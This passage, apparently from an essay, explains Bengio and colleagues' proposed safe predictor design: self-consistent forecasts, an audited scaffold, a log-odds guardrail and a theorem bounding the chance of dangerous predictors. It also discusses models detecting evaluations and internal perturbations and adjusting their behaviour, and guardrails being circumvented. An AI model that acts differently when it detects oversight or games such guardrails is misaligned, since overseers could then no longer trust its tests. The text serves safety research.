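This partly settles the question that past data leave open. "Will the bank fail?" is ambiguous when the answer affects the bank, so the predictor must answer a separate question for each possible publication, such as how likely failure is if the published forecast is 40%. Each of these questions has one correct answer under the posterior. But historical records contain no cases in which this predictor's own forecasts affected the outcome, so the network must still generalise correctly to such cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations where forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

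The bank has three self-consistent forecasts, 5%, 30% and 90%, so someone still has to decide which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a *scaffold*, ordinary code around the predictor that must follow explicit rules that people have audited. One permitted rule is to publish the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which for the bank is 5%. This is steering, because the code selects the forecast for its effect on the depositors, but the aim is written down where others can inspect and dispute it. Heitzig would use a fixed mathematical rule instead, so that the choice no longer depends on human judgement.

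### The guardrail

The scaffold also contains a *guardrail*. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer comes out, and how likely if the system declines to answer. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm after release − log-odds of harm after declining ≥ α

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. The odds that the bank will fail are 9 to 1 after a public yes and 2 to 3 after silence, so the yes multiplies the odds by 13.5, a difference of 2.6 in natural logarithms. If the designers set the limit α so that the odds can at most double, the guardrail withholds the yes but releases a no, which lowers the odds.

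But depositors who knew how the guardrail worked would soon realise that silence meant yes. The chance of failure after silence would then rise from 40% towards 90%, and withholding the answer would save nobody. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to situations in which declining to answer is the cautious option and say that others need separate treatment, so their analysis does not cover the bank.

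Small risks can also add up. If each of 20 answers raises the odds of some harm by 10%, and the effects multiply, the odds end up 6.7 times as high, although no single answer came near the limit. Designers therefore also need to limit the total risk from everything the system releases.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that systematically underestimated harm could disable it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the second limit, compared with a system that never answers. The honest posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Their central theorem is

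P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by grouping predictors into narrow bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior overall. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. So at any stage of training, at most C × R of the predictors in each band are dangerous, and the same limit applies to all predictors together. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

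The arithmetic resembles the 2^k bound for short answers. Both limit how much selection can raise an outcome's probability above its level under random choice, so both help only when the outcome would be rare without selection.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of them. That takes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration and don't assume that the errors are actually independent.

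The independence matters a great deal, though. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. If 1% of predictors made this mistake, about 1% would be dangerous. A related weakness, acknowledged in the appendix to the proof, is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if training hardly penalises harmful errors. Nobody has calculated R for a real system.

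The argument for rarity covers only harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. It doesn't cover the bank, because a single wrong "yes" could make the bank fail.

As for C, consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small value. If nothing in training depends on what published answers cause, training has no direct reason to favour dangerous predictors, but it could still do so by accident. The theorem assumes a limit on this, and the proof is a few lines of algebra once one grants it. The wider safety argument needs several more premises:

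- The data processing must separate established facts from claims that somebody made, and nobody may have chosen the data to bring about a particular result.
- The prior must be neutral about outcomes.
- The data must contain enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant dangers.
- A system that used the exact posterior behind the guardrail would have to stay within the limit on total risk.
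- Every choice that the scaffold makes must follow audited rules.

A simpler result doesn't depend on C being small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it eventually becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. However, we can't tell from this result how safe the predictor is before it gets close to the posterior, and every real system stops at some point before fully converging.

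Researchers could try to refute the rarity claim by training many predictors to a similar level of accuracy and searching for dangerous ones. If they found many, R would be too large. If they found none, they still couldn't be sure, because a sample of a few thousand networks is too small to measure a share as low as one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, honest errors that come from too little data or computing power, or agents built on the predictor. For example, a scaffold might use an untrusted AI agent to propose actions and the predictor to check them. The whole system could then pursue goals even if the predictor had none. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar problem in a common type of AI system where one part chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates how much reward each will bring.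 A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no reason to influence the world.

The argument also covers only one predictor. If the same people read forecasts from two counterfactual oracles, the oracles can together produce the self-fulfilling forecast that each would avoid alone.

### Looking for steering inside a model

Tests of a system's behaviour can fail if it recognises them. Bengio and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) as evidence that AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. This is a reason to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, as interpretability researchers try to do.

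Researchers would have to show that the bank oracle's internal model of the depositors affects an answer it shouldn't affect, not just that the model exists. They could ask for the chance of failure if no answer appears, and then raise the oracle's internal estimate of how depositors would react to a yes from 90% to 99%. An honest answer would stay at 40%. If it changed, the oracle would be taking its readers' reactions into account where they were irrelevant. This applies Kenton and colleagues' test to the system's beliefs about the world instead of to the world itself.

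The experiment requires researchers to find the right part of the network and change only that part. The oracle might also detect the change. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Fornasiere and others that language models detect some kinds of random disturbance to their internal activity, and suggest that models may even be able to detect when they are being trained.

The design by Bengio and colleagues relies partly on explanations in words. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor gives each of them a probability. These probabilities feed into the final answer, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other, so a plausible story that doesn't support the conclusion makes the predictor less accurate. But a network may also contain information that it never expresses in words. Getting a model to reveal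 all the information it contains is an open problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say they have solved only part of it. For the rest, they rely on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

They also suggest looking for warning signs during training. Researchers could compare predictors of similar accuracy and check whether anything that guides training, such as the size and direction of the next adjustment, helps identify the dangerous ones. If it does, training could be making dangerous predictors more common by accident, and C may be large.

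When steering comes entirely from training, it may not depend on any beliefs the system has about its readers. If developers had kept only the versions of an oracle whose forecasts came true after publication, the surviving version might just have a habit of answering no when asked whether a large bank will fail. It would need no model of the depositors, and altering its beliefs about them would not change its answers. To learn why it had the habit, investigators would need the developers' records of which versions they discarded and why.
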